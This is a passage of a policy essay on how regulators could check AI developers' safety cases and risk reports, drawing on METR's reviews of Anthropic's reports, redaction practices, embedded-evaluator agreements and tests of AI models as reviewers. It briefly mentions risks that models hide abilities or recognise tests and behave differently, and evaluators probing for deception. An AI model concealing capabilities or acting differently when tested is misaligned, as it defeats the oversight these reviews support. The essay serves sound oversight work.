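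Their suspicion of the adversarial "risk case" is less convincing. They note that British defense authorities have rejected risk cases, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But the military was deciding whether to rename a document, so its decision is weak evidence of whether a second document arguing the other side would help a reviewer.

### Who uses safety cases

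In Britain, safety cases are well established in nuclear power, offshore oil and military aviation, and have spread to health care and high-rise buildings. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their company-wide frameworks, though the policy they cite for Anthropic is from 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year and helped write the cyber template, but it can't require companies to submit safety cases.

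The EU's AI Office comes closest to requiring safety cases. Under Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, companies write a justification and failure conditions. These are roughly a top claim, an argument and a set of defeaters, although companies don't have to lay them out that way.

Some system cards also contain pieces of a safety case, such as Anthropic's comparison of Haiku 5.5 with stronger models. If that comparison were written as a safety case, it would include the assumption that a model weaker overall is also weaker at biology, and a reviewer could then ask for the supporting scores.

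### Shared templates and borrowed reasoning

A common template could save a regulator a lot of time. Suppose twelve companies each submit a cyber safety case, and a specialist needs 60 hours to understand and check one written from scratch. All twelve would take 720 hours. If the companies all use the same argument, the specialist might spend 100 hours examining it once and then 25 hours on each company's evidence, for a total of 400. These numbers are invented, but a saving of that size seems plausible.

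A mistake in the shared argument would then appear in all twelve safety cases. Companies might also stop thinking about whether the argument fits their own model. Kelly warned that when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, the writers may be forcing their problems into a structure that somebody has already accepted. The Military Aviation Authority refuses to provide a template because it doesn't want people to fill one in with little thought. A current AI model could complete a template in minutes and make it sound convincing.

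The trials of reporting checklists also give some reason to worry, since authors could complete a form without improving their papers. A template for arguments is riskier than a form for test results, because a company has to find a sample question to fill in a blank field but can simply sign a ready-made paragraph on why its tests are adequate.

The best compromise is probably to standardize the layout and have each company write its own argument. Every safety case would have the same headings for the top claim, sub-claims, evidence, assumptions and defeaters, with a page number for each piece of evidence. Software could flag passages that matched another company's filing.

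The regulator could also require each company to add at least one defeater that isn't in any published template, and to name the person who tried hardest to prove the safety case wrong. An official could then phone that person and ask what they found, since half an hour talking to a Nimrod mechanic would have been more useful than rereading the reports.

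## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

An official who has no time to question a developer's engineers may be able to read a report by someone who has questioned them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments since October 2025. These reviews are the most detailed public record of what it takes to check a single AI submission.

Most of these reviews cover Anthropic's Risk Reports. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, and part of it closely resembles a safety case. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognize tests more often than it believes.

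### A missing answer counted as a "no"

Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could see what the redactions hid from other readers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, though METR and Anthropic disagreed about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was.

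METR's next review was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and poorly framed, and that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

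METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. A regulator that recorded only whether METR agreed would have missed the more useful finding that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't support its conclusion.

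The reviewers needed more than the report's text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they also saw five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone without technical expertise could have caught the miscounted survey answer, but only with access to the individual responses.

METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it first received it and one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections. It recommended that people read the first. This practice is worth copying because a regulator that keeps only the corrected filing loses the record of what the company got wrong. The review came out late, in May, and didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced in April.

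### Whether progress had doubled

METR had also objected in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it. Six months later, this became the main issue in METR's review of the August report.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the review, explains it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

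In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. There, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

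In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The public sentence accurately described the central estimate. However, measurements of AI progress are far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and "not yet" suggests that Anthropic knew the figure was below 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

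The public document left out both the estimate and the doubt, so nobody could have found this problem from it alone. The private document was nearly enough by itself, since an official could probably have used it and simple arithmetic to notice the mismatch within a day or two, without visiting Anthropic. This strongly supports giving regulators unredacted reports, as the EU Code does for Model Reports.

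### What the extra access added

METR needed much more access to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

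With data on only the public models, a reader could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. Adding data on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. It also raised the estimate based on benchmark scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR's team was not unanimous, and its view that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up was a subjective judgment.

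Anthropic didn't dispute most of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Cotra, working from the public version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It isn't clear how much METR's work contributed to the change.

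### About 750 hours

METR's work required the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

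At the 1,400 productive hours a year assumed earlier, this comes to about 750 hours, or the time needed for two and a half full reviews. Those hours covered both the October estimate and the review of one section of the August report, which concerned the same question. The two people in California's proposed Cal OES posts would have to spend more than a quarter of their year on one such investigation. Ten full-time readers at the EU's AI Office could complete about 18 a year if they did nothing else.

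The investigation was also slow compared with the release schedule. METR published its opinion of the July 15 models 16 weeks after that date, long enough for about five more releases at Anthropic's 2026 pace.

METR has also done much quicker work. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report, without any further material, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

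| METR's review | Time or staff | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days with the model | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests of its own | Could review and edit the summary |
| August report on misalignment, October | Three authors | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto the review, but did neither |
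| August report on automated research, plus the October estimate, November | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

Anthropic could have blocked the October review but cut nothing from it. METR had more freedom in November, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, probably because the November reviewers had seen far more that Anthropic had reason to withhold. The formal terms of a review are therefore a poor guide to how much readers will learn from it.

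SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had about a week to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It already had its own tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and a week may be enough to run a prepared test and read some of the answers. But a week leaves little time to investigate a surprising score or design a new test, and none to learn how a company makes its decisions. A regulator should treat a result from such a short engagement as another test score, not as a second opinion on the company's whole argument.

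### The access agreements of late 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories of sensitive information that it defined beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

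OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delayed finding could be out of date by the time it appears.

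Setting categories in advance may not limit redactions much. Anthropic considers information about computing power and training, for example, to be commercially sensitive. Evidence about the pace of AI progress consists largely of such information, so a developer that applied the categories honestly could still redact most of it. Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

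METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers might still have been unsure after seeing the full evidence, since METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

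A regulator can use METR's table as a list of what to request. A company's reason for hiding evidence from competitors doesn't apply to officials who keep it confidential, and the AI Office can already demand information. In the United States, Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### The case for relying on outside reviewers

The best reason for regulators to use these reviews is that regulators would rarely have the resources to do the same work themselves. An evaluator inside the company can also ask a researcher what a number means and get an answer that afternoon. An official who reads the review first can go straight to the weakest part of the submission, which for the February report would have been the survey.

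The evaluators depend on the company for access. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and runs on donations, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information, and no law requires it to renew the arrangement. METR therefore risks losing the access that makes its reviews useful, much as the assessors who privately told FedRAMP about problems with Microsoft's cloud service risked losing a client.

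METR's record so far is reassuring on this point. It criticized the February report harshly in May, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. But this is only one company, and it had publicly promised stronger outside assessment. An evaluator with a legal right of access could criticize a less willing company just as freely. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

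The shortage of qualified people is harder to address quickly. METR is on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's, and it also gives technical assistance to the AI Office. If its staff share a blind spot, the two companies and the regulator could all miss the same danger. The AI Office should ask another evaluator for a second opinion on the most important claims, even if that evaluator is less experienced.

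Evaluators also tend to choose their own questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra defends this approach, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify, so investigators should form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. Cotra adds that they should publish as much of that evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Anthropic's redactions kept the November assessment from fully meeting that standard.

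Cotra is probably right about how to discover new dangers, as the July attack on Hugging Face suggests. But a regulator also needs every company to answer the same question, and reviews guided by an evaluator's interests may leave gaps. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, but not its section on chemical and biological weapons. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

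METR took a more uniform approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. It first wrote private reports, and the companies approved what it could disclose. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting three questions for every company and letting the evaluator choose the rest. Illinois could do this with the audits it will require from 2028.

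### AI models as readers

AI models can read a 186-page report in minutes, so they could help ease the shortage of reviewers. How much they help depends on whether the regulator wants them to find missing items or to judge arguments.

Current models should be good at the first job. A model with both versions of the August report could probably have found that only the private one included the sentence about exceeding a factor of two. It could also have found the miscounted answer in February if it had the individual survey responses. An official can confirm either finding quickly, which isn't true of the summaries Elsa generated for FDA staff.

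Models appear to be much worse at judging arguments. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called *TASTE*, in which a model compares two AI safety proposals and chooses the better one. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Random guessing would score 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, it would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 attempts, so even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from luck. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports a November 2026 rerun with three newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it. A score slightly below chance could also be luck, but the rerun gives no sign that newer models are better at this task, despite their rapid progress on others.

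TASTE is an imperfect guide to how well a model can review submissions, because choosing between two research ideas is different from checking whether evidence supports a claim. The 77% estimate also suggests that people often disagree about the right answer. A model may be better at spotting a gap in one company's reasoning than at predicting which project experts would prefer. Until someone tests this, a regulator shouldn't use a model's opinion to decide which arguments get a full review.

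Almost any model could generate the objection that a survey was small, because that objection applies to most surveys. Judging whether such a flaw matters is harder. In METR's review of the February report, the reviewers had to make that judgment, and they concluded that the evidence was inadequate but the claim was still true. A model that listed 40 objections without ranking them would create more work for an official.

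Developers already use AI to review their own submissions. Anthropic's August report includes about two pages in which Claude reviews the misalignment assessment. Such a review might catch errors before the company files, but a regulator shouldn't count it as independent.

Nobody appears to have published a study of how accurately AI models grade system cards or safety frameworks, but a regulator could run a small one cheaply. Reed and colleagues have scored three companies' reports against STREAM's criteria, so officials could have several models score the same reports and compare the results. Those scores may be in the models' training data, so the officials should also take a newer system card, delete ten required items from it and count how many of the omissions each model flags. To test judgment, they could leave every item in place but change one test result so that it no longer supports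 the company's conclusion.
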